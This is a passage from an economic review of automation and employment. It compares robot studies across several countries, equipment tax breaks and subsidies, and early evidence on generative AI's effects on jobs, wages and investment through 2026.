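A comparison between zones misses the effects they share. These include much of what could offset displacement, such as cheaper goods and new investment across the country. In the example economy, investment raised the wage by 11 per cent after automation had lowered it, and the comparison would miss any part of that gain the zones shared.

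The effect that a comparison between zones misses can also be negative. Before national saving responds, exposed zones with a high return on capital may attract investment that would otherwise have gone to other zones. Wages would then fall in those zones too, and the comparison would understate the harm.

### From six jobs per robot to three

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the national effect with a model in which commuting zones trade with one another. In this model, robots in one zone also benefit people elsewhere, because they make the goods that other zones buy cheaper and generate additional capital income that households across the country share.

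Acemoglu and Restrepo took several numbers in their model from outside the regional data. In the model, a robot does the work of three people in the tasks it takes over and cuts the cost of those tasks by about 30 per cent. The elasticity of substitution is one between industries and five between competing goods from different zones. They then chose the responsiveness of labour supply and robot supply so that the model reproduced their local estimates.

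| One more robot per thousand workers | Local effect | National effect |
|---|---|---|
| Employment rate | −0.39 points | −0.20 points |
| Wages | −0.77% | −0.42% |
| Jobs per robot | −6 | −3.3 |

The national figure amounts to about 400,000 jobs. The model predicts that the number of robots would rise by 136 per cent over the period, close to the actual rise of 139 per cent. This supports the model's account of why firms bought robots, but it does not test how much other zones benefited.

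The fitted supply elasticity of robots is only about 1.3, so the price of robot services rises steeply as firms use more of them. Much of the cost of a robot goes to local specialists who install, program and maintain it, and they can charge more when demand grows. A large part of the savings therefore goes to them instead of lowering the price of goods. If the supply of these specialists grows over time, the productivity effect should grow too.

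The benefits they describe do not include a general rise in investment, and they leave the study of new tasks to later research. The national estimate is therefore a better guide to the first decade or two than to the long run. They also urge more caution about the national estimate than about the local effects.

### German service jobs

Germany uses far more robots per worker than the United States. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, applied the same method to 402 German regions between 1994 and 2014, when the average region added 4.6 robots per thousand workers. They used social security records, which let them follow individual workers from job to job.

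In Germany, each robot eliminated 1.7 manufacturing jobs and added 2.0 jobs outside manufacturing, for a net gain of 0.3, but this figure is uncertain. Dauth and colleagues calculate standard errors in two ways. For total employment, one implies a range from a loss of about two jobs per robot to a gain of two and a half, and the other from a loss of four to a gain of almost five. The German data are hard to reconcile with a local loss of six jobs per robot, but a smaller net loss is still possible.

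Nearly all the new service jobs were in firms that serve other businesses, such as computing, cleaning and security companies. Hotels, restaurants and hairdressers hardly grew. This suggests that manufacturers with lower costs bought more from local suppliers, which is consistent with the productivity effect. But German companies were also outsourcing more, and Dauth and colleagues think that automation may have accelerated this. If a factory dismisses its cleaners and hires a cleaning company, the statistics show fewer manufacturing jobs and more service jobs even though the work is the same.

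The job gains outside manufacturing also depended on robots in the car industry, while the job losses in manufacturing were similar whichever industry used the robots. Germany exports many cars, and cutting costs is worth more in a large market. Robots in other industries or countries may therefore not lead to as many new service jobs.

Restrepo similarly thinks displacement was of comparable size in the two countries, since American zones lost two or three manufacturing jobs per robot. But in his view, the gains from robots may have been larger and more local in Germany, partly because exposed regions there also contain companies that make and install them.

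Few German factory workers lost their jobs to robots. Existing manufacturing workers became more likely to stay with their employer, often in a new and better-paid occupation, while factories hired fewer young people. Workers who had to leave their plant earned less afterwards. Displacement was concentrated in regions with weaker unions. German institutions thus seem to have affected who was harmed, and perhaps how many jobs disappeared.

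These results don't measure the effect on Germany as a whole. In an earlier presentation, *Adjusting to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2018) say that estimating national effects requires a model, and they use one by Acemoglu and Restrepo to estimate some of them. They estimate that robots raised productivity but lowered the labour share and wages. In the 2021 paper, the average effect on wages is close to zero, with a small loss in manufacturing and a small gain elsewhere.

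### Robots across seventeen countries

Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at work*, compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. They estimate that robots added 0.36 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker, or about 5 per cent over the period. Total factor productivity also rose, and the prices of goods fell. The productivity effect depends on these cost savings, so industrial robots were probably not so-so technologies in most of these countries.

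Graetz and Michaels found no significant fall in total employment, although the share of low-skilled workers fell. The World Economic Forum's *How much do robots affect jobs and productivity?* (2015), which summarises an earlier version of their study, also reports that robots raised wages and had no significant effect on the labour share.

The result for the labour share is puzzling. On Restrepo's reading, when an industry goes from having no robots to using as many as car makers do, its value added per worker roughly doubles or nearly triples, while average wages rise by about 10 per cent. Its labour share must then fall by between 43 and 59 per cent, which should be visible in a direct estimate. Either the direct estimate is very imprecise, or comparing such extreme cases exaggerates how much robots raised productivity.

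The expected pattern is clearer in American industries. Restrepo reports that ten additional robots per thousand workers were associated with 12.5 per cent more value added, 6.25 per cent fewer jobs and a labour share 5 percentage points lower.

Comparisons between industries have a missing intercept too. If shops hire the workers that car makers shed, we cannot tell from the comparison whether shops would have hired as many people without robots.

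### Job gains in Japan

Japan has used industrial robots longer than any other large economy. Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2022), in *Robots and Employment*, studied 13 Japanese industries from 1978 to 2017, using the price of robots instead of their number. Welding robots became cheaper much faster than assembly robots, so robot prices fell more for makers of transport equipment, who do a lot of welding, than for makers of electronics.

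When robot prices in an industry fell by 1 per cent, the industry used 1.54 per cent more robots and employed 0.44 per cent more people. Its output grew by 0.62 per cent. Its product prices fell by about 0.26 per cent when Adachi and colleagues excluded electrical machinery, which has unreliable price data. Employment rose for men and women, young and old, and people with and without degrees. The results were similar when the researchers used export prices for robots, which depend less on Japanese demand, or dropped the industries that buy the most robots.

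Cheaper robots in tasks already automated could not have done this alone, because robots were a tiny part of costs. If robots account for 1 per cent of an industry's costs, a 1 per cent cut in their price saves 0.01 per cent of those costs, far too little to lower product prices by 0.26 per cent. Adachi and colleagues explain the gap by assuming that robots became cheaper and more capable at the same time, so that the price of robots also reflects the automation of new tasks. They cannot separate the two, so their estimate combines deepening with automation, and it may also include other changes that helped the same industries.

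Their regional results come closer to the American design. One more robot per thousand workers had these effects on a Japanese commuting zone:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Number of people employed | +1.9% |
| Manufacturing employment | +5.9% |
| Population | +1.8% |
| Employment rate | +0.1 points, not statistically significant |
| Average hours per worker | −1.9% |
| Hourly wage | +4.0% |

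Employment in these areas grew mainly because their population did. If people moved in from other parts of Japan, those parts lost workers, and the national gain is much smaller than 1.9 per cent. Average hours also fell by as much as employment rose, so total hours worked hardly changed. The clear gain is in hourly pay, because earnings per worker rose by about 2 per cent despite the shorter hours.

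The employment effect also looks suspiciously large. An increase of 1.9 per cent is 19 more workers per thousand, or 19 for every robot. Robots may have helped their industries grow, but it is hard to believe that each one alone brought that many people to a region.

Adachi and colleagues suggest that Japanese employment practices made workers less likely to resist robots. Employers offered long-term contracts, pay rose with seniority, and each company, rather than each occupation, had its own union. A welder whose task disappeared could expect another job in the same company, much like the German workers who stayed at their plants.

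### Why adopters grow

Firms that install robots usually hire more people. Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo found this in French manufacturing between 2011 and 2014, and Restrepo reviews similar studies by Koch and colleagues for Spain and by Humlum for Denmark:

| Country | Sales or value added | Employment | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | +20% | +10% | −4.3 points |
| Spain | +25% | +10% | −6.5 points |
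| Denmark | +20% | +10% | −10% |

Danish adopters also reduced the share of wages that went to production workers, such as welders and assemblers, by 20 per cent within five years.

Some of this growth would have happened without robots. American firms that adopted robots were already growing faster than their competitors, and firms may buy robots when they expect more orders. Even if robots caused all of the growth, total employment in the economy might not have risen.

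Restrepo's formula for the change in an automating firm's employment shows why. The change equals (η − ε) × the fall in unit cost − the share of labour's tasks lost, where η is the elasticity of demand for the firm's product and ε is the elasticity of substitution. In the example economy, unit cost fell by 2.0 per cent and labour lost 8.3 per cent of its tasks. If only some firms automate, and each sells a product so similar to its rivals' that η is 10, then with an ε of one its sales rise by about 20 per cent and its employment by about 10 per cent, as in France.

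Now suppose that these adopters initially produce a fifth of national output, and that the country's capital and labour are fixed. National output rises by only 0.4 per cent, because a fifth of the economy saves 2 per cent. Most of the adopters' additional sales must come from their rivals:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters' share of sales | 20% | 23% | +3 points |
| Adopters' share of all jobs | 20% | 21.6% | +8% more jobs |
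| Rivals' share of all jobs | 80% | 78.4% | −2% of their jobs |
| National labour share | 60% | 58.8% | −1.2 points |
| Average wage | 1.176 | 1.158 | −1.5% |

A comparison between firms could find that automation raises employment by 10 per cent even when it lowers demand for labour across the country, because firms that automate can grow at their competitors' expense. French and Spanish data confirm that adopters there grew in this way.

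A firm's growth does not protect everyone who works there. Bessen and colleagues followed Dutch workers whose employers suddenly spent a lot on outside automation specialists. According to Restrepo, these workers became more likely to leave, and over the next five years they lost a total of 10 per cent of one year's income compared with similar workers elsewhere.

An older case shows the same difference between current and future workers. When American cities switched to mechanical telephone exchanges between 1920 and 1940, the number of young women who worked as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that existing operators were 8 percentage points less likely to have a job afterwards, and that many of those still working had moved to worse-paid occupations. Young women who entered the labour market later were as likely to work as earlier entrants had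 been, though perhaps for lower pay.

Another French study, by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, looked at manufacturers that import automation equipment. It used improvements at their foreign suppliers to isolate purchases that did not depend on French demand. Employment rose in whole industries as well as in individual firms, so the job gains did not come entirely at the expense of French rivals, though French manufacturers could still have taken customers from producers abroad.

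Aghion and colleagues conclude that growth in sales outweighed displacement. Restrepo doubts that there was much displacement, because neither the labour share nor production workers' share of wages changed. The study follows firms that had already bought equipment from a supplier and then bought more or better versions, so he regards these purchases as deepening. The unchanged labour share supports his view, since the labour share fell in all three groups of robot adopters.

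### Tax breaks and subsidies for equipment

Policies that make equipment cheaper give more direct evidence of how additional capital affects jobs. Between 2001 and 2011 the United States let firms deduct the cost of machines from their taxable profit earlier than usual. Suppose a firm facing a tax rate of 35 per cent buys a machine for $100 and would normally deduct $20 a year for five years, beginning immediately. At an interest rate of 7 per cent, those deductions save tax worth about $31 today. Deducting the full $100 immediately saves $35, which lowers the net cost of the machine from $69 to $65, or by about 6 per cent.

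The plants that Curtis and colleagues studied hired more people without any growth in wages or productivity. Restrepo adds that the plants' labour share did not fall and that they did not seek more skilled workers.

The task model predicts this lack of productivity growth for deepening, so it need not mean that the policy failed. If capital accounts for 40 per cent of a plant's costs and becomes 6 per cent cheaper, unit costs fall by about 2.5 per cent. With an elasticity of demand of 5 and an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, sales rise by about 10 per cent and employment by about 11 per cent, so sales per worker fall slightly. They would rise if the plant instead used the tax break to automate many of its tasks.

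A single plant can hire at the going wage, but if every plant received the tax break, they could not all find 11 per cent more workers. They would compete for the same people until higher wages had used up the saving. With the example economy's income shares and an unlimited supply of capital, making capital 6 per cent cheaper raises the wage by about 4 per cent and need not raise employment. So even if a study finds more jobs and no higher wages at the plants that benefited, the policy could still raise wages and leave employment unchanged nationally. However, the government would have to make up the lost tax revenue, and the gain would be smaller if the supply of saving were limited.

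In Finland, Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri studied a programme that subsidised specialised equipment. Subsidised firms sold more and employed more people, again with no change in their labour share or the mix of skills they hired. Restrepo explains this result differently from the American one. He says the Finnish programme led firms to buy machines for new products, which may create tasks for people instead of removing them.

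Under a Chinese programme, some cities subsidised automation itself by paying part of the price of robots and computer-controlled machine tools. Cheng and colleagues compared firms across cities and found that a 10 per cent subsidy lowered firms' labour share by 2 to 3.5 percentage points. All three policies made machines cheaper, and the difference in their results is consistent with firms having bought different kinds of machines.

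The American and Finnish results are therefore encouraging about investment in general but less informative about automation. They do not show that firms would also hire more people if the cheapest new machines could take over their workers' tasks.

### Why an average of the robot studies would mislead

The robot studies measure different outcomes, so an average of their estimates, which would probably be near zero, would have little meaning. The American estimate is for a zone's employment rate, the Japanese one is for its number of workers, and the French one is for a firm's growth relative to its rivals. The effect can be positive for every firm in the sample and still be negative for the country, as in the calculation above.

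The studies also provide less independent evidence than they appear to, because those for the United States and Germany and the comparison of 17 countries all use the same federation's robot counts. In all of them, the car industry is by far the heaviest user of robots. It had 38 per cent of existing robots in the period Acemoglu and Restrepo studied, and German car makers added more than 100 robots per thousand workers over twenty years. Another study of the same industries would add little about how automation affects warehouses or offices.

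Whether automation is found to raise or lower employment can depend on how it is defined. Katja Mann and Lukas Püttmann used patents to measure automation in American commuting zones and found that employment grew in zones with more automation. They counted as automation any invention that works independently, which included 90 per cent of patents in computing and communications. Coelli and colleagues repeated the analysis for 1980 to 2010 but counted only inventions that can replace workers in some of their tasks. Restrepo reports that they found a negative effect on employment.

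## What generative AI has done through each channel so far

Generative AI produces text, images and computer code, so it can do office tasks that industrial robots cannot. It has spread quickly since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 25 per cent of American business establishments now use AI, including more than 60 per cent of those in computing and publishing. *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (Smith, 2026) reports that two-thirds of surveyed Texas firms used AI in May 2026, up from 40 per cent two years earlier.

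Payroll records show how many people work in occupations that AI can affect, and the national accounts show how much firms invest in AI hardware. Cost savings, new tasks and the number of tasks that have moved from people to AI are harder to observe, so economists infer them from surveys and comparisons between occupations.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of displacement comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month up to June 2026. They divide occupations into five groups by how much a language model could speed up their tasks.

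Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to generative AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

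A gap this large barely affects total employment. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 per cent of them worked in the exposed groups in 2022, so the shortfall is little more than 1 per cent of all jobs in the sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of economy-wide job losses.

Employers have hired fewer young people for jobs exposed to generative AI, but they have not dismissed more of them. Base pay has hardly changed, although the data exclude bonuses and shares. The payroll data therefore resemble the case in which wages cannot fall, so firms employ fewer people instead.

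Records of how people use Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, help distinguish uses of AI that displace workers from other uses. Anthropic sorts requests by whether Claude does a task for the user or helps the user do it. Where use of Claude to do tasks was one standard deviation more common, employment of the youngest workers grew by about 10 percentage points less. Use of Claude as a helper shows no such link for the youngest workers and is associated with slightly faster employment growth for people over 40. The task model predicts this pattern, but the evidence relies on Anthropic's own classification of its users' requests.

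### Other explanations for the gap

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies were ending a pandemic hiring boom. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the estimates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compare the most and least exposed fifths of occupations while controlling for other influences:

| Controls | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
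|---|---|
| None | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points, not statistically significant |

An earlier note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), concludes that interest rates do not explain the especially large fall in entry-level hiring well. The table supports this conclusion, but the note's measure of interest-rate sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect of higher rates on office work.

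Education matters more, but it is unclear whether to control for it. Doing so removes part of AI's effect if AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at college, but removes a source of error if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared. The two estimates, −18 and −9 points, therefore give a range.

Exposed occupations had also done unusually well during the pandemic. Their relative employment rose by 13 points up to mid-2020 and has since fallen by 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the earlier gain, which was gone by November 2022, but relative employment then kept falling for more than three years.

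The most serious doubt is about the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points, within the margin of error, in the American Community Survey, a large national survey. The national figures may have worsened since 2024, as the ADP figures have.

Comparing occupations also raises the missing-intercept problem seen in the robot studies. If a graduate who would have become a programmer takes a job in a less exposed occupation, employment falls in one group and rises in the other, so the gap between them overstates the number of jobs lost. Still, interest rates and remote work don't obviously explain why older workers in the same occupations were spared, or why the harm was greatest where people use AI to automate. AI probably accounts for part of the gap, but these data cannot show how much.

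### No effect at Danish workplaces

If AI is displacing young workers, the firms that use it should be hiring fewer of them. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, tested this in Denmark, where people have taken up AI about as quickly as in the United States. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants and teachers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024.

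Workers who used chatbots earned no more and worked no less than comparable workers who did not. The estimates are precise enough to rule out average effects above 2 per cent, and there was no effect among daily users either. Young people's employment in exposed occupations declined in Denmark, as it did in the United States, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

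This is strong evidence against the simplest explanation, that a firm adopts a chatbot and stops hiring beginners. But some employers may have hired less because they expected better AI soon, and others may have lost orders from customers who now use AI to do the work themselves. A comparison between adopters and non-adopters can miss both effects. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise similar objections to such studies.

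The Danish records also end 18 months before the American ones, at a point when the American gap was still widening. Chatbots in 2024 mostly answered questions and drafted text, so a null result from that period is weak evidence about the effects of later systems that do long tasks on their own.

### Call centres

Customer service is one of the occupations most exposed to chatbots, and its employment has fallen worldwide. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that the number of call-centre workers is 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen year on year in each of the latest eight quarters, and in no earlier quarter in data that go back to 2009.

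Call-centre employment first declined in rich countries. In middle-income countries, it used to track other office employment, but since ChatGPT appeared it has stalled or fallen while other office employment has kept growing. A general slowdown is therefore an unlikely cause, but there may be other causes specific to call centres, such as customers preferring apps to phone calls.

Lower costs could still lead companies to buy more customer service. The economist Emma Harrington, quoted in a Fortune (2026) article about offshore call centres, thinks that AI makes labour easier to trade across borders by lowering language barriers. Earlier research found that automatic translation of listings on the auction site eBay raised exports by 17.5 per cent. But moving a call-centre job from Ohio to Manila does not change the worldwide number of these jobs, which has fallen. So far, any extra demand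 has not made up for the lost work.

Few of the people who leave benefit from growth elsewhere. Revelio Labs finds that in middle-income countries, 10.8 per cent of those who change jobs move into technical support, customer success, or software and data roles, where median pay is 7 to 13 per cent higher. Half of those who change jobs move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money, so the national wage could recover completely without their pay recovering.

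### Time saved and output gained

The productivity effect depends on how much AI lowers costs. Danish workers report the largest time savings at workplaces that encourage chatbot use, provide a company version and offer training. There, 19 per cent say they save more than an hour a day. If each of them saved exactly one hour of an eight-hour day and nobody else saved any time, the workplace would gain 2.4 per cent of its working hours. Even in these favourable conditions, this gain is close to the smallest effect on earnings the study could detect.

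Saving time also does not necessarily raise output. In the survey, 85 per cent of chatbot users say they spend the saved time on other tasks, which may be worth less to the employer than the original work. Total wage bills at workplaces that promote chatbots have not changed relative to those at other workplaces.

Humlum and Vestergaard also find no difference in how many jobs these workplaces created or eliminated, or in whom they hired. The wage bill therefore probably stayed stable in 2024 because displacement and expansion were both small, rather than because two large effects offset each other. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a survey of firms in several countries that likewise found widespread adoption but little perceived effect on employment or sales per worker.

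The gains may take time to appear in statistics. Firms first have to train people and reorganise work, and national accounts record little of this effort as investment. Measured productivity can therefore look poor at first and improve later, as some economists think happened with computers. This delay would explain the missing gains, but they would also be missing if current uses of AI were so-so technologies, and the Danish data do not show which explanation is right.

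### From exposed jobs to national totals

Goldman Sachs economists estimated AI's net effect on American employment by scoring occupations on how far AI can replace workers and how far it can assist them, then relating these scores to recent job growth. They concluded that AI had lowered employment growth by about 16,000 jobs a month over the preceding year and raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. AlgeriaTech's *The Math Behind 16,000 Monthly Job Losses* breaks the monthly figure into about 25,000 jobs lost to replacement and about 9,000 added by assistance to workers.

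By this estimate, the gains offset a little over a third of the losses. The overall loss was probably smaller, because the estimate does not fully capture hiring to build data centres. By June the bank put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries that AI affects. All these numbers are inferred from occupation scores, so if exposed occupations grew slowly for some other reason, the method would count that as an effect of AI.

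Company announcements give a more direct count of jobs lost to AI, but an unreliable one. According to Lichtenberg, Goldman found 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies attributed to AI, or about 5,000 a month. The count misses jobs that firms leave unfilled, and the payroll data suggest that most of the adjustment happens this way. It can also include layoffs that AI did not cause. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 planned cuts in May 2026 and for 1,265 in October, and the technology cannot have changed that much in five months. Some firms may also cut jobs to pay for AI equipment, whether or not AI can do the work.

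Irwin and Brown (2026) report a much larger figure in *1m+ missing jobs*, where they find that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if such jobs had kept growing as they did between 2005 and 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

AI is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall. Even if it had reduced employment by 16,000 every month since ChatGPT appeared, the total would be about 770,000, or half the missing jobs. The analysis behind the figure also mentions higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. A trend that starts in 2005 is also a poor way to estimate how many office workers employers would want in 2026.

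### Building data centres and using them

Capital accumulation has the clearest numbers of any channel. Lichtenberg reports that companies worldwide will spend more than $1 trillion on AI-related investment in 2026. In the United States, annual investment in AI hardware is $697 billion, or 2.1 per cent of GDP, above its 2022 level.

Goldman also estimates that the kinds of construction work that data centres need employ 319,000 more people than if they had followed the general trend in construction since 2022. Subtracting the 208,000 layoffs from this figure doesn't show whether AI has created jobs on balance, because the layoffs are dismissals announced over three and a half years, while the 319,000 is the gap between current employment and a trend. A slump in house building would lower that trend and so increase the 319,000, even if no further data centres were built.

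The two kinds of labour demand also differ in how long they last. Suppose 1,000 electricians spend two years wiring a data centre. The project raises demand for their labour even if nobody ever switches on the servers, but that demand ends when they finish. The gain in Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory begins only then, when the servers make machine tasks cheaper and more plentiful. This raises labour's marginal product, the amount that one more hour of human work adds to output, for as long as the firm maintains or replaces the equipment.

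Jobs building data centres therefore belong to the first channel in the old compensation theory, in which making the machines creates work. Their number depends on how much firms invest each year. Investment at its present level would sustain these jobs but add no more. If it fell back to its 2022 level, most of the extra jobs would disappear, however useful the finished data centres were.

The American Edge Project estimates that the data-centre boom will create about 4.7 million temporary construction jobs but only 697,000 permanent jobs running the centres (Fortune, 2026). Goldman Sachs expects the United States to also need roughly 500,000 more workers by 2030 to meet growing demand for power.

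For now, construction is supporting a weak labour market. American employment fell by 6,000 in November 2026, even though specialist contractors for commercial building added 8,800 jobs and makers of metal products, computers and electronics added 6,500. The rest of the economy lost about 21,000 jobs.

The lasting effect on wages is harder to observe, but the task model can estimate it roughly. American capital is worth about three years of output, so extra investment of 2.1 per cent of GDP adds about 0.7 per cent to the capital stock each year, before wear and tear. With a capital share of 0.40 and an elasticity of substitution of one, this raises the wage by about 0.3 per cent a year. That much extra investment would not keep up with very rapid automation, since automating the example economy's five tasks within five years required about seven times as much.

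AI investment may also replace other investment. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, better AI raises the return on AI capital, so households move their savings into it. Total saving changes little at first, so the stock of ordinary machines and buildings shrinks. If the same is happening now, the capital stock is growing by less than the spending on data centres suggests.

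### Cheaper AI: deepening or more automation?

AI has improved much faster than lathes or welding robots did. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* cites estimates by the economists Anton Korinek and McKelvey that American spending on computing for AI grew by more than 140 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, while AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000 per cent a year. These rates imply that the computing cost of a given amount of AI output fell by roughly 89 per cent a year.

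Spending on AI computing more than doubled every year, which suggests that AI did more than become cheaper in tasks it already did. Cheaper AI in the same tasks would have been pure deepening, and workers would have lost nothing to it. It would also have reduced spending, because when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, users spend less on a task that a machine does more cheaply, as the car maker did with its improved welding robots. Most of the growth must therefore have come from AI doing additional work or from companies building capacity before they need it.

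Additional work done by AI does not necessarily displace people. Some of it is work that people used to do, but some, such as summarizing a report that nobody would otherwise have read, would not have been worth doing without AI. The widening gap in young people's employment is consistent with AI taking over more tasks as it improves. But no study separates the effect of cheaper AI in old uses from that of AI in new ones, so the size of the deepening effect on wages is unknown.

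### New tasks that come with AI

In the Danish survey, about 8 per cent of chatbot users whose employers did nothing to promote AI had taken on entirely new tasks because of it, compared with about 17 per cent of those whose employers did promote it. The new tasks include drafting material with chatbots, checking what AI produces, and writing rules for its use. Some people who have never used a chatbot also report new tasks, presumably because they deal with what their colleagues make with it.

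The survey shows that new tasks appear quickly, but it doesn't show that they offset the loss of old ones. It counts everyone who has a new task, even if that task is only ten minutes a week of checking AI output. New tasks also help labour only where people keep an advantage over machines, and better AI may soon check the work of other AI. Korinek and Suh would describe most of these tasks as combinations of existing ones.

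The evidence from pay is slightly stronger. Chatbot users were more likely than other workers to have changed occupation since 2022, often to IT support or office support. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but too few switched to raise users' average earnings. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots let people enter better-paid occupations by giving them access to expertise they lack. However, early adopters may be more ambitious and might have switched anyway.

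With earlier technologies, people under 30 were the most likely to do new work. In occupations exposed to AI, however, employers are hiring fewer people in their early twenties. Irwin and Brown report that in the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements for beginners in industries that use AI widely was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average. New tasks may arise in work suited to experienced staff, which would leave beginners without the jobs in which they used to learn.

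### Forecasts from modest to drastic

Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) is the best-known modest forecast. As Humlum and Vestergaard summarise it, AI will add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over ten years. Acemoglu multiplies the share of tasks that AI will affect, about 4.6 per cent, by the average cost saving in them, about 14 per cent, to get a total gain of a little under 0.7 per cent. If capital grew until its rental rate returned to its old level, a gain of this size would raise wages by about 1 per cent over the decade.

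Both assumptions now look low. The assumed cost savings came from experiments with early chatbots, and AI has since become far more capable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the best score on one set of software problems rose from 4.4 per cent in 2023 to 71.7 per cent in 2024. They also cite a later study in which AI matched or outperformed professionals on nearly half of the work tasks tested. Adoption by American firms is also 2.3 percentage points higher than they predicted six months earlier.

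If AI affected 20 per cent of tasks and saved 27 per cent of their cost, the same calculation would give a gain of 5.4 per cent over the decade, eight times the original forecast. The larger gain would not necessarily be better for workers. In the example economy, people do 60 of every 100 tasks, so they would lose a third of their work if AI completely took over 20 of them. Slow output growth also does not imply slow adoption, since so-so technologies can spread widely.

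*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* estimates what more AI capital would do to wages. In its baseline, 10 per cent more AI capital has these effects when hours worked and other capital stay the same:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Output | +1.38% |
| Wage | +0.35% |
| Labour share | −1.03%, or about half a percentage point |

The formulas behind the table are short. Let ε be the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI, α the income share of ordinary capital, and s_a the share that AI receives of what labour and AI earn together. If AI capital grows by 1 per cent, the percentage changes are:

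wage: s_a × (1/ε − α)

labour share: −s_a × (1 − 1/ε)

The baseline sets ε at 2 and α at 0.33, which makes s_a 0.206. The wage rises if ε is below about 3, and the labour share falls if ε is above 1. When ε is between these values, as in the baseline, workers earn more but receive a smaller share of national income. The open-economy model of Bastani and colleagues produces the same result for Europe.

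The fall in the labour share is less certain than the paper suggests. The paper argues that assuming an elasticity of 2 between capital and labour is cautious, because the estimates it cites mostly lie between 0.4 and 0.7. The assumption is cautious for the wage, but at an elasticity of 0.5 the paper's formula implies that more AI capital raises the labour share.

The baseline also gives AI capital about 14 per cent of national income, which is surely far too much for today's economy. Suppose it earns 2 per cent instead, and its effective quantity rises to 21 times its old level within a year, as Korinek and McKelvey's figures for AI output would suggest:

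| Elasticity between labour and AI | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +2.0% | +4.9% | from 65% to 67% |
| 2 | +14.6% | +3.5% | from 65% to 59% |

American output grew by far less than 15 per cent in both 2024 and 2025. Either the elasticity is well below 2, or a 21-fold increase in AI output yields less than a 21-fold increase in useful work. The model also has no boundary between human and machine tasks, so its figures cover the effects of AI capital accumulating or improving, but not the loss of further tasks to AI.

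At the other extreme, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 per cent within one to five years. The ADP data show no economy-wide job losses up to June 2026, but most of that period is still to come. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a projection between these extremes.

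The business cycle makes all these forecasts hard to check. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman expects another year of few hires and few layoffs. Goldman economist Joseph Briggs finds that companies have usually waited for recessions to lay off workers replaced by automation. The low number of layoffs in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about how AI will affect jobs. If firms behave as they did before, the largest losses will come during a downturn, when economists will find it hardest to separate the effect of AI from the effect of falling demand.
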